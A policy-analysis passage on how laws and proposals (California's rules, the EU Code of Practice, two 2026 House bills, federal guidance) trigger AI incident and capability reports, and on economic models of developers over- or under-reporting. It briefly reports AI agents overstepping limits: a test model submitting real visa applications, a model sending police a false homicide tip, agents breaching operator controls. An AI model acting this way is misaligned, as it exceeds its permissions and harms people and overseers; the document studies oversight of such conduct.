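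The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. A signatory would find it harder to stay silent about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately.

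The Code's nearest equivalent to a capability report is the model report, which a signatory sends to the AI Office before releasing a model with systemic risk. It describes the signatory's evaluations, its analysis of the risks and its reasons for considering them acceptable. Because the release triggers the report, the developer has to file one regardless of the results and can influence only its contents, as under the American proposal of 2024.

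### Two bills in the House of Representatives

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in the U.S. House in June 2026, comes closest to a real capability trigger. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set the coverage thresholds, which could be based on capability. A covered developer would have seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that "reportable activity" has occurred.

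Some of this activity involves incidents, such as the theft of model weights or a model's attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system. The rest involves capabilities, including those that "could materially enable or accelerate" cyberattacks on important systems. Another item covers a model's potential to help people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they otherwise could not. A developer would also have to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can greatly speed up AI research.

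But a capability doesn't occur on a particular date. The seven days for reporting start when the developer has a reasonable belief, and Merrow's chief scientist could say he wouldn't have one until the larger trial was over. To punish the delay, officials would have to show that nine successes against five were already enough for a reasonable belief.

The bill also covers near misses if the incident or harm was "reasonably likely to occur" and only luck or an outsider prevented it. It excludes events that the developer's own safeguards helped to prevent. In most near misses, several things helped to prevent the harm, so a developer that doesn't want to report one can usually point to one of its safeguards.

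Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about every report, within 48 hours if it presented an "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm" and within 30 days otherwise. According to Moran's announcement, printed in the Gladewater Mirror, evidence of a model improving itself would also reach Congress within 48 hours, but the bill's text applies that deadline only to imminent or ongoing risks. A company that wanted attention would have a reason to describe its risk as imminent, because its confidential report would then reach the Speaker of the House within 48 hours.

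The maximum fine is $2 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The bill has no specific penalty for exaggeration. Courts couldn't use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Governments couldn't use the information "to regulate" that developer, although they could use it to respond to a threat to national security or public safety. These limits protect only the developer that files, so officials could apparently still use Merrow's report when writing rules for its rivals, as its head of policy hopes.

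The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, focuses on incidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It adopts California's four kinds of incident but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds therefore require no harm. The breach in July would have been much more likely to qualify as a loss of control under this bill, although the bill doesn't define that term.

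A developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. This wording is stricter than Moran's on one point, because the deadline starts when the developer learns the facts, so it couldn't gain time by declining to conclude that an incident had occurred.

Large developers would also send a quarterly summary of "an assessment" of the risks from internal use. The federal wording implies that an assessment must exist, unlike "any assessment" in California's law. The bill's ban on misleading statements is weaker than California's. It covers false impressions that a developer knowingly creates in its public report on a new model, but doesn't mention confidential incident reports, although the general federal law against false statements to agencies would still apply to them.

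A report under this bill could lead Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the possibility of renewal. The threat of suspension would discourage companies from exaggerating the danger of their own models, but also from reporting real dangers.

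In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. By 1 December, Politico had reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The original bill would override the laws of California, New York and Illinois on the subject. The new version would override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Moran became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to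 reintroduce them.

### The White House demand of October 2026

The administration acted on incidents before Congress did. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real one online. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

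The task force described this as a national security duty. But its statement included no means of checking compliance and no penalties, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays accounts by Anadolu Agency and Axios. On 17 October, Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after Trump created it on 4 October.

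Three federal agencies published more careful definitions on 16 October, in a list of practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). A near miss falls short of an incident but presents a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agencies ask companies to report both to the government voluntarily, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

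The breach at Hugging Face fits this definition much better than California's. The definition requires only that the agents did something significant that nobody had told them to do and that it broke the operator's controls, without any need to establish deception, injury or catastrophic risk. The near-miss definition is also broader than Moran's, because it includes events that a safeguard stopped. This breadth helps people learn from near misses, but a cautious company that tests thousands of agents could find a foreseeable risk nearly every day.

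A company can also avoid the definition by blaming an outsider. If someone planted instructions that misdirected the agent, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of a security company, calls this exclusion a blind spot.

He also points to delays in detection. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company didn't detect it for 72 days. Requiring "immediate" disclosure does little to prevent such delays if the requirement applies only once the developer notices the incident. California's 15-day deadline also runs from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that watches its agents closely.

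### "Can", "could" and "cannot rule out"

A capability trigger needs to specify how much help from the model counts and how sure the developer must be. Most of these texts specify neither. Merrow's trial shows how much difference these choices make. If Merrow has no other evidence and considered every possible gain equally plausible before the trial, the results imply roughly a 75% chance that the true gain is at least 10 percentage points, a 50% chance that it is at least 20, and a 25% chance that it is at least 30.

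If the law requires a report when a model *can* help a novice, Merrow may stay silent. Its confidence interval includes zero, so the company can truthfully say it hasn't shown that the model helps. This wording also makes exaggeration harder, because an official can ask for a demonstration.

California's "will materially contribute" standard makes it even easier to justify not reporting. The law requires only a risk of disaster, but the disaster has to involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Merrow tested only one planning step, so it could point out that a novice would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen, and that it had no evidence about those steps.

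The wording in Moran's bill, "could materially enable or accelerate", favours filing. An even chance of a 20-point gain satisfies "could" on almost any reading. The bill also requires the help to be at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that "could pose serious risks", but this narrows the trigger little because it too requires only that something "could" happen. A company that didn't want to file would have to argue that the gain was not material.

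Developers use the phrase "cannot rule out" in their own announcements, but the reporting duties in California's law and the two House bills don't. A duty that used it would turn a lack of evidence into a reason to file. Merrow can't rule out even a 40-point gain, which still has a probability of about 9%. Suppose it then tests 400 people, 200 in each group, and exactly a quarter of each group succeeds. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about -8.5 to 8.5 points. Merrow can now rule out a 10-point gain, but ruling out a 5-point gain would take more than 1,150 volunteers. If the duty were worded as "cannot rule out", nearly every developer would have to file nearly all the time, and their reports would be true but useless. An agency could fix much of this by specifying the size of the gain and the level of confidence.

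A trigger based on estimated risk depends on still more assumptions. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

added risk per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

Suppose a developer called Merrow must report if its model adds more than a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of an attack that kills over 50 people. Merrow assumes 10 serious attempts a year and estimates that the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03%. The added risk is 1 in 500, so Merrow must report. If Merrow assumes three attempts instead, the added risk falls to about 1 in 1,700, and it doesn't have to. Nobody has good figures for the number of attempts, so Merrow could defend either assumption. It could also lower the estimate by assuming that its safeguards will stop most misuse, which wouldn't affect a trigger based on capability alone.

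### Duties that begin with the developer's own assessment

Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that companies would avoid looking for dangerous capabilities also applies to reporting triggers. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a reporting duty, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously.

Suppose Merrow's larger trial costs $200,000 and has a 30% chance of producing a result that the company must report. A report would delay the release at a cost of $4 million. The trial's expected cost is then $200,000 plus 30% of $4 million, or $1.4 million. If Merrow skips the trial, it pays nothing and has nothing to report, so it doesn't have to hide a result or distort an estimate.

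California's requirement to summarize "any assessment" has this weakness, though the law limits it. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. A company that has promised to test whether its models can help with biological weapons can't quietly stop testing. But each company writes its own framework, so it can promise very little.

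A legal minimum and a fixed reporting schedule would both help. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which holds that periodic reports remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. Under a fixed schedule, a company that has done no tests has to say so, and officials can ask why.

### Results and conclusions

When a trigger depends on a conclusion, such as "substantial" help, the developer controls both the test and its interpretation. If the trigger is a stated result instead, the agency decides in advance how to interpret it. Merrow can dispute whether nine successes against five show substantial help, but it can't dispute that they are a 20-point gain.

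The agency has to require a trial as well as set a threshold, and it has to specify a minimum trial size so that developers can't keep their trials too small to count. If a quarter of novices succeed with or without the model, a 40-person trial has about a 10% chance of showing a gain of 20 percentage points or more. A company that wanted such a result and ran five trials would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one. A single 200-person trial would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of showing a gain that large.

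Developers could still influence the result by recruiting weaker volunteers for one group, marking answers generously or prompting the model badly. But these choices leave records that an official can compare with the required procedure, so they are easier to check than a conclusion that a few executives reached in a meeting.

The most serious objection is that suitable tests don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, says there are no agreed ways to evaluate self-improvement, loss of control, or even help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Under the framework, a federal centre would develop these evaluations later, with the companies it measures. The critique compares this with a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, for which the government still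 hasn't settled the definition of a reportable incident four years later.

This is a good reason not to write a particular score into a statute, but officials can require reports before the tests are perfect. Developers would submit the results of the tests they already run, with the comparison groups and the number of attempts, on a fixed date. They would not have to judge whether the model is dangerous. Once a test proves reliable, the agency can set a threshold for it.

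| Trigger | Example | Who judges | Room to under-report | Room to overstate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | AI Incident Reporting Act | Developer | Wide: wait for another trial | Wide: "could" is easy to satisfy |
| Risk estimate | A yearly limit on added risk (invented) | Developer | Wide: assume few attempts | Wide: assume many attempts |
| Periodic risk summary | SB 53, quarterly | Developer, on a set schedule | Moderate: assess very little | Moderate: choice of wording |
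| Incident with harm | SB 53; EU serious incidents | Developer, though victims may also know | Narrow once the harm is visible | Narrow: outsiders can check |
| Incident without harm | FRONTIER Act | Developer | Moderate: "loss of control" has no definition | Moderate: logs can expose exaggeration |
| Near miss | AI Incident Reporting Act; federal guidance of October 2026 | Developer | Wide: credit a safeguard, or don't look | Wide: speculate about what might have happened |
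| Stated test result | 20-point gain in a required trial of 200 people (invented) | Agency sets the threshold; developer runs the test | Narrow, apart from weak elicitation | Narrow, if every trial counts |

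## What economic models say about when developers would report

A loosely worded trigger lets a developer report too much or too little, depending on what it stands to gain or lose. Economists have modelled similar choices by banks, polluters, salesmen and expert advisers. Their models show which penalties and rewards would lead to more or fewer reports, and what must be true for a remedy to work, but they can't measure how AI developers behave.

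### A rule for when to file

Suppose a developer believes with probability p that its model has a dangerous capability. Filing a report costs it c in staff time, lawyers' fees and delay. It also brings a private benefit b, such as influence over rules that will burden its rivals. If the danger is real and the developer stays silent, officials catch it with probability q and fine it F. If the danger isn't real and the developer files, officials penalise it with probability a, and the penalty is G. On average, the two choices are worth:

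filing: b − c − (1 − p)aG

silence: −pqF

The developer files when filing is worth at least as much as silence, which gives the rule:

p ≥ (c − b + aG) / (qF + aG)

The right-hand side is the developer's cut-off, the lowest belief at which it files a report. The rule is an illustration and assumes that the developer cares only about expected money.

Suppose filing a report costs $2 million. Moran's bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day, so a developer that failed to report for 50 days could be fined $100 million. If officials have a 50% chance of finding out, the expected fine, qF, is $50 million.

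| Developer | b | qF | aG | Files when its belief is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains nothing from filing, heavy fine for silence | 0 | 50 | 0 | 4% |
| Gains nothing, light fine | 0 | 5 | 0 | 40% |
| Gains from filing, heavy fine | 3 | 50 | 0 | Files everything |
| Gains from filing, light fine | 3 | 5 | 0 | Files everything |
| Gains from filing, heavy fine, penalty for unfounded reports | 3 | 50 | 23 | 30% |

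In the top row, Merrow's lawyer files once the chance of danger reaches 4%, because the expected fine for staying silent is so large. Cutting that expected fine to a tenth raises the cut-off to 40%. After its trial of 40 volunteers, Merrow estimated about a 25% chance that the true gain was at least 30 percentage points. If the law defines danger as a gain of that size, Merrow files under the heavy fine but not under the light one.

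With b at 3 and c at 2, Merrow gains $1 million from every report before any penalty, so the head of policy files everything, whatever the size of the fine for silence, F. Only a penalty for unfounded reports brings the cut-off back to 30%, and its expected value has to be about $23 million, for example a 23% chance of losing $100 million.

Smaller fines for silence therefore stop defensive over-reporting but not strategic overstatement. They do reduce the penalty needed to deter overstatement. With qF at 5, an expected penalty of about $3.6 million for unfounded reports would restore the 30% cut-off. Officials could also try to reduce b. Once b is below c, the fine for silence again affects when developers report.

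### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Economists have modeled defensive reporting by banks, which must report transfers they suspect are money laundering. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) models one bank, one government and one transfer. It is a draft of an article whose final version appeared in 2011.

Neither the bank nor the government knows whether the transfer is criminal, but both know how common laundering is. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal, either high or low. It then decides whether to file a report, at a further cost. The government sees whether the bank reported, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent transfer. Nobody can reconstruct the signal later, so a court can't judge whether the bank's suspicion was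 reasonable.

Takáts's formulas also work for an invented AI example. Suppose one model in five is dangerous and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time. A positive result then means a 50% chance of danger, and a negative result means about 6%. Suppose also that the government puts effort into each case in proportion to the chance of danger, so that it uncovers the truth about half of the models that test positive and about 6% of those that test negative.

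If developers report only positive results, the government receives 32 reports for every 100 models. It uncovers the truth about half of the reported models and about 6% of the others, which confirms about 8 of the 20 dangerous ones. If developers report every model, a report carries no information. The government then spreads its effort evenly, with the same average effort per model as before, and uncovers the truth about a fifth of the models, which confirms 4 dangerous ones.

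The size of the fine determines which case occurs. If filing costs 2 and testing costs 1, the fine has to be at least about 174 before a developer will test its models and report the positives. Above about 578, it also reports the negatives. At that point, the fine multiplied by a 6% chance of danger and a 6% chance that the government finds it equals 2, the cost of filing. This is the filing rule with b and aG set to zero.

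Takáts calls the result an "information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue falls once rates get too high. Successful prosecutions rise with the fine at first, then drop back to the level with no fine. Society is worse off under a very heavy fine than under none, because it catches the same number of launderers but also pays for monitoring and paperwork.

He found some support for the model in American bank filings, and he proposes three remedies. The government can lower the fines, or offer a safe harbour, a period in which it promises not to fine banks with a good reporting record. It can also charge a fee for each report, because each one makes the others less useful and that loss doesn't fall on the bank that files it. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that they discourage weak reports without taxing the banks.

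His model also implies that fines should fall as the harm gets worse. Officials investigate more harmful crimes more thoroughly, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and keeping the fine unchanged would lead it to report everything. In the model, if the harm doubles, the fine should be halved. Legislators who have just read about an alarming AI model are likely to raise fines instead.

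A fine can produce selective reports only if filing is expensive enough relative to testing, and this condition is harder for AI to meet. In the invented example, testing can cost at most 2.4 times as much as filing. Merrow's larger trial would cost $200,000, while a "short and plain statement" of the kind California requires might cost $10,000. If testing costs 20 times as much as filing, any fine big enough to make Merrow run the trial would also make it report whatever the trial found. A filing fee of about $73,000 would bring the ratio down to 2.4.

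A fee also discourages strategic overstatement, which the banks in Takáts's model have no reason to commit. Under the filing rule, a fee of $16 million raises the cut-off to 30% even for the developer with a private benefit of $3 million. But a developer would pay the same fee for a true warning as for an empty report, and few legislators would want to charge a company for warning them about a biological weapon.

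Takáts assumes that a bank can't file a report without monitoring, because the form requires details. But Merrow could write, without testing anything, that it "cannot rule out" a danger, so a heavy fine might produce a report but no test. A law that required test results in every report would prevent this.

### Whether a few developers can flood an agency

Extra reports can dilute the ones that describe real dangers, so that an investigator finds fewer of them. Suppose she has time to check 10 reports a year. If developers file 10 and 4 describe real dangers, she finds all 4. If they file 60, of which 5 describe real dangers, and she checks 10 at random, she finds about 0.8 on average. That is about a fifth as many, even though developers reported one more real danger.

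American banks were already filing hundreds of thousands of suspicious activity reports a year in 2004, the last year in Takáts's data. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds in its 2024 proposal, which would mean at most 60 quarterly notices a year. A small office can read 60 notices but can't rerun 60 two-month uplift trials, so dilution remains possible when officials need to verify the notices.

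The investigator can, however, use the reports' contents to choose which to check first. In Takáts's model, the government learns only that a report exists, whereas a capability report can include the number of volunteers, the comparison group and every score. If those details let her put the five real dangers among her first 10 checks, the other 50 reports do little damage. Defensive reports should be easy to sort, since a lawyer who files to be safe has no reason to hide that the evidence is weak. Because a strategic developer does have a reason to hide weak evidence, its reports would go to the top of the pile. With so few developers, overstatement looks like a bigger threat to the investigator's time than defensive reporting.

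Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated an agency with more AI risk reports than it could handle. It received about 25 reports a month from users, 12 from crowdsourced testing projects and 5 from experts. They compared handling reports in order of arrival, at random, by priority, and by priority with a balance of risk types. The two priority methods handled severe risks better, but could neglect problems that ordinary users reported and discourage those users from reporting again.

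The priority score rises with a risk's potential damage and with how easily people can run into it or exploit it. The simulation draws the damage figures from fixed probability distributions, so nobody in the simulation can exaggerate them. A real developer that supplied its own damage estimate could move up the queue by raising that estimate.

Another difference from Takáts's model is that the same few developers would file year after year. Officials could keep a record of which developers' alarms had proved right, and a developer that expected to need officials' trust later would have a reason not to over-report. But the record would be short, and a developer that had raised two false alarms might still be right about its next model.

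### Self-reporting by offenders

Laws often treat people who confess better than people who get caught. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show that an offender will confess if the sanction for confessing is no larger than the sanction for getting caught multiplied by the chance of being examined. If the sanction for getting caught is $10 million and the chance of an examination is 20%, he will accept a sanction of up to $2 million for confessing. A $2 million sanction leaves his expected sanction unchanged, so the law deters as much harm as before, and the authorities no longer have to examine those who confess.

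The model predicts that a developer that has withheld a dangerous finding will report it late only if the law makes the penalty for doing so clearly lower than the penalty for being discovered. Kaplow and Shavell think that actual reductions for self-reporting are often too small. They also point out that some offenders don't know they have broken a rule, such as a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin. Similarly, a developer that hasn't tested its model can't report dangerous capabilities it doesn't know about, however much the penalty is reduced.

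Kaplow and Shavell's model depends on nobody gaining from a false confession. Innocent people stay silent because confessing costs money and the model excludes rewards for reporting. A capability report carries no sanction and may bring a benefit, so a developer may have a reason to report a dangerous capability its system lacks.

It also reverses their advice on whom to examine. In the version of their model with several offences, the authorities examine non-reporters most often and never examine people who confess to the worst offence. That is sensible for polluters, but an agency that applied this policy to AI would accept the most alarming capability reports without examining them, and those are the reports a strategic developer would write.

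They also consider examiners' mistakes. Their formulas imply that free immunity for every report can cause defensive over-reporting if officials sometimes mistakenly punish innocent firms that stay silent. Suppose examiners clear 10% of the guilty and wrongly condemn 15% of the innocent. Silence then costs a guilty firm $1.8 million on average and an innocent one $300,000. If confessing costs an amount between those figures, only guilty firms confess. If it costs less than $300,000, innocent firms confess too, to be safe.

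### Cheap talk and inflated reports

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message. When the two want somewhat different actions, the sender can convey only which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in. In the most informative of the possible outcomes, the receiver learns more when their interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected the proof and confirmed the theorem. In the extreme cases described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), a sender whose interests are identical to the receiver's can reveal everything, and one whose gain is always the receiver's loss can reveal nothing useful.

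In one example, danger is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely beforehand. The agency wants a response exactly as strict as the danger, and Merrow wants one 10 points stricter. Merrow can then credibly tell the agency only whether the danger is below or above 30. The agency would answer "below 30" with a strictness of 15 and "above 30" with 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a true score of 30, Merrow's ideal is 40, which is equally far from both answers. At lower scores it prefers the milder answer and at higher scores the stricter one, so it has no reason to lie. If Merrow wanted a response only 5 points stricter than the agency did, it could credibly report which of three ranges the danger fell in. If it wanted one at least 25 points stricter, it could not credibly convey anything about the danger.

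This suggests that an agency shouldn't ask a developer with a stake in the outcome to rate its own model on a ten-point scale without requiring evidence, since most of the points would mean nothing. In the model, cheap talk doesn't fool the agency on average, because the agency knows Merrow's bias and allows for it. The assumption that the agency knows this bias is doubtful for AI, because Merrow might gain from stricter rules or lose from a delayed release. If the agency can't tell which matters more to Merrow, it doesn't know whether to treat Merrow's report as too high or too low.

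Most false reports carry some risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) assumes that bigger lies hurt the sender more, for example through a penalty after a random audit. In the outcomes it studies, almost every sender still exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a sender who told the plain truth would look less dangerous than it is. Exaggeration shrinks towards zero as lying becomes more harmful to the sender, but some of the most dangerous senders always make the same claims as each other at the top of the scale.

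An agency should therefore expect many reports in the most serious category on its form. In Moran's bill, that category would be "imminent or ongoing" risk, which sends a report to Congress fastest.

### Evidence a developer can hide but not fake

Kartik traces the opposite assumption, that senders can withhold information but can't lie, to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and chooses which to show the buyer. If showing them costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is left out, so the salesman does best to show everything.

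Suppose Merrow wants to look dangerous and reports nine successes out of twenty without the comparison group's result. A sceptical official assumes that the comparison group did just as well, which would mean no uplift. Merrow therefore looks more dangerous if it reveals that the comparison group had only five successes. For the same reason, it would also reveal the results from the other four of its five prompting methods, provided the official knows that Merrow tried them.

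That proviso is the weak point, because an official can't be sceptical about a trial she has never heard of. The argument therefore works only if the agency learns which tests a developer has run. The official also has to know what the developer wants, because she should assume that missing data show danger if Merrow wants to look safe, but no danger if it wants stricter rules.

Complete disclosure has a further limit, because the developer chooses the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who must by law report everything an investigation finds but decides how to investigate. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that reaches 50%. The prosecutor can choose an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are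 guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows these rates, so he gives each of the 60 a 50% chance of being guilty and convicts them all.

A developer that wanted restrictions could do the same by using an over-sensitive test and reporting every result honestly. It would get 60 models restricted, 30 of them dangerous. Disclosure rules don't prevent this, so the agency has to choose the test or at least approve its design.

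Testing and reporting also cost money, and Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) examines whether sellers will do too much or too little of them. A sceptical agency can cause either problem. It might push a small company into running trials that give officials little information, or the company might decide that it is cheaper to let officials assume the worst.

### Raising rivals' costs

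The theories above take the developer's private benefit as given. Steven Salop and David Scheffman suggested one source of it in 1983. They argued that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs enough. The rivals then charge more or sell less, which lets the firm raise its own price. The theory assumes that the firms compete for the same customers and that the measure burdens the rivals more. Applied to reporting, it predicts alarming reports from developers that could easily comply with the rules those reports encourage.

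Suppose a rule on downloadable models would cost Merrow $3 million a year but would also force its cheapest rival to raise its price, so that Merrow could charge each of its 2 million customers $4 more a year. Merrow would take in an extra $8 million and come out $5 million ahead each year. If one report raises the chance of the rule by 10 percentage points, that report is worth $500,000 to Merrow for each year the rule lasts. If the rule lasts only one year, that is well short of the $2 million cost of filing.

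A developer 50 times Merrow's size, with 50 times as much to gain, would cover the same cost by raising the chance less than one percentage point. Strategic overstatement is therefore more plausible for the largest companies, and for reports that arrive while officials are drafting a rule. The motive to overstate is weaker because other companies could gain from the rule without filing anything, and because officials might restrict the company that filed, for example with a suspension order under the FRONTIER Act.

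The effect of a rule on competitors is also hard to foresee. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it. It finds that weak safety requirements can backfire. A developer that overstates a danger to get a particular rule could misjudge who the rule will hurt.

### Models of AI regulation from 2025 and 2026

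Recent formal work on AI regulation covers parts of this problem. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats regulation as mechanism design, the study in economics of how to design rules so that people with private information do best by behaving as the designer wants. Here the regulator is the designer, and the model providers hold the private information.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) includes mandatory incident reports in a model of how much an AI vendor spends on reducing risk. The vendor's extra exposure is the scale of enforcement it faces multiplied by the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a form the regulator can act on. The vendor does more to reduce risk when this exposure is larger. According to the paper, a reporting duty contributes little if its scope is narrow, incidents are under-reported or follow-up is weak.

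Over-reporting could weaken the duty in the same way. If the scale of enforcement is 10 and a large number of weak reports cuts the probability of a usable report from 80% to 20%, the vendor's exposure falls from 8 to 2. The agency would then have less information, and vendors would have less reason to make their systems safe.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) suggests using its simulation to test transparency mandates and audits of voluntary safety commitments, but reports no results for either. The models from these two years cover compliance, incidents and audits. None of them covers a developer that profits from an alarming capability report, so any prediction about such a developer has to come from the older theories.

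*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) comes closer to the question of false alarms, with a game in which commentators decide whether to report accurately on AI developers. When commentators lose little from wrong information and gain little from accuracy, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. Commentators aren't developers, but the result supports the last row of the table above, where only a penalty for unfounded reports restores the cut-off.

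### Penalties on conclusions and penalties on evidence

Under the filing rule, a penalty for unfounded reports deters honest developers more than the strategic developer it is meant to restrain. The expected penalty of $23 million gives the strategic developer a cut-off of 30%, but a developer with nothing to gain has a cut-off of 34%, and one that would lose $4 million from a delayed release has a cut-off of 40%. If legislators also cut the expected fine for silence to $5 million, a developer with nothing to gain waits until it is 89% sure.

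Experience with liability supports the same conclusion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes evidence from cyber insurance that firms suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours or other incentives to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, cites European aviation, which combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment.

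Penalising wrong conclusions still has some merit, because it makes developers test before they file. Suppose Merrow thinks the danger is 50% likely and gains $3 million from a report that costs $2 million. Without a penalty, it earns $1 million by filing at once. With an expected penalty of $23 million for an unfounded report, filing at once loses $10.5 million on average. Merrow does better to spend $200,000 on the larger trial and file only if the danger is real. But the agency would hear nothing until the trial ended.

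A reporting rule can instead penalize developers for misstating their evidence. Merrow would then pay nothing if it reported nine successes against five in the comparison group, gave the confidence interval, and said it couldn't rule out substantial help from the model, even if a later trial of 400 people found none. It would be fined for hiding the comparison group, even if the model turned out to be dangerous. An honest developer's expected penalty for reporting falls to zero, so its cut-off for reporting again depends on the fine for not reporting.

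*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a condition under which such a penalty deters. The paper concerns AI agents that submit evidence for their proposals, but the arithmetic also applies to companies. If misleading evidence costs no more to produce than honest evidence, the chance of detection must be at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If misleading evidence gains Merrow $3 million and the penalty is $10 million, officials need to catch it about 23% of the time. With a penalty of $30 million, about 9% is enough. Auditors don't have to catch every case, but they need access to the developer's records.

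The rules should also protect companies that make honest mistakes. A company that miscounts one volunteer should face a smaller penalty than one that deletes a control group. California's exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is one way to make this distinction.

A scoring rule is a compromise between the two kinds of penalty. The developer states a probability that the danger is real and, once officials know the answer, pays an amount proportional to the square of its error. Suppose the payment is $10 million times the squared error, and Merrow believes the probability is 25%. Merrow minimizes its expected payment by reporting 25%, and claiming 90% would add about $4.2 million. If its private benefit rose steadily from zero to $3 million as the claim went from 0 to 100%, Merrow would still exaggerate, but only to 40%.

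*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) uses a scoring rule to penalise companies whose AI systems drift from what they declared. It warns that a company can corrupt the scheme if it controls how outcomes are judged, so the judge has to be independent. All five of its studies use synthetic data. For capability reports, someone would also have to establish whether the danger was real, which for a biological weapon may take a long and expensive trial.

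Penalties on evidence leave a large gap because they don't deter accurate reports of weak evidence. A developer with a private benefit of $3 million can accurately report a trial that shows almost nothing, add that it can't rule out a danger, and collect the benefit if officials or legislators react to the filing itself. Officials can't punish the developer because nothing in the report is false. Under the filing rule, they can stop such reports only by charging a filing fee, which developers with true warnings would also have to pay, or by keeping the benefit below the cost of filing.

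## What happened under reporting duties in other industries

The filing rule implies that heavier fines for failing to report will bring in more reports, and that many of the extra ones will be weak. Banks offer the best test of this, because economists have tried to assess the quality of their reports of suspected money laundering.

### American bank reports from 1996 to 2004

US banks send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that passes them to investigators. Takáts compared national figures for fines, reports and prosecutions to check his model of crying wolf. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for unfiled reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and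 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering rose until 1999 and then declined, although the estimated volume of laundering barely changed.

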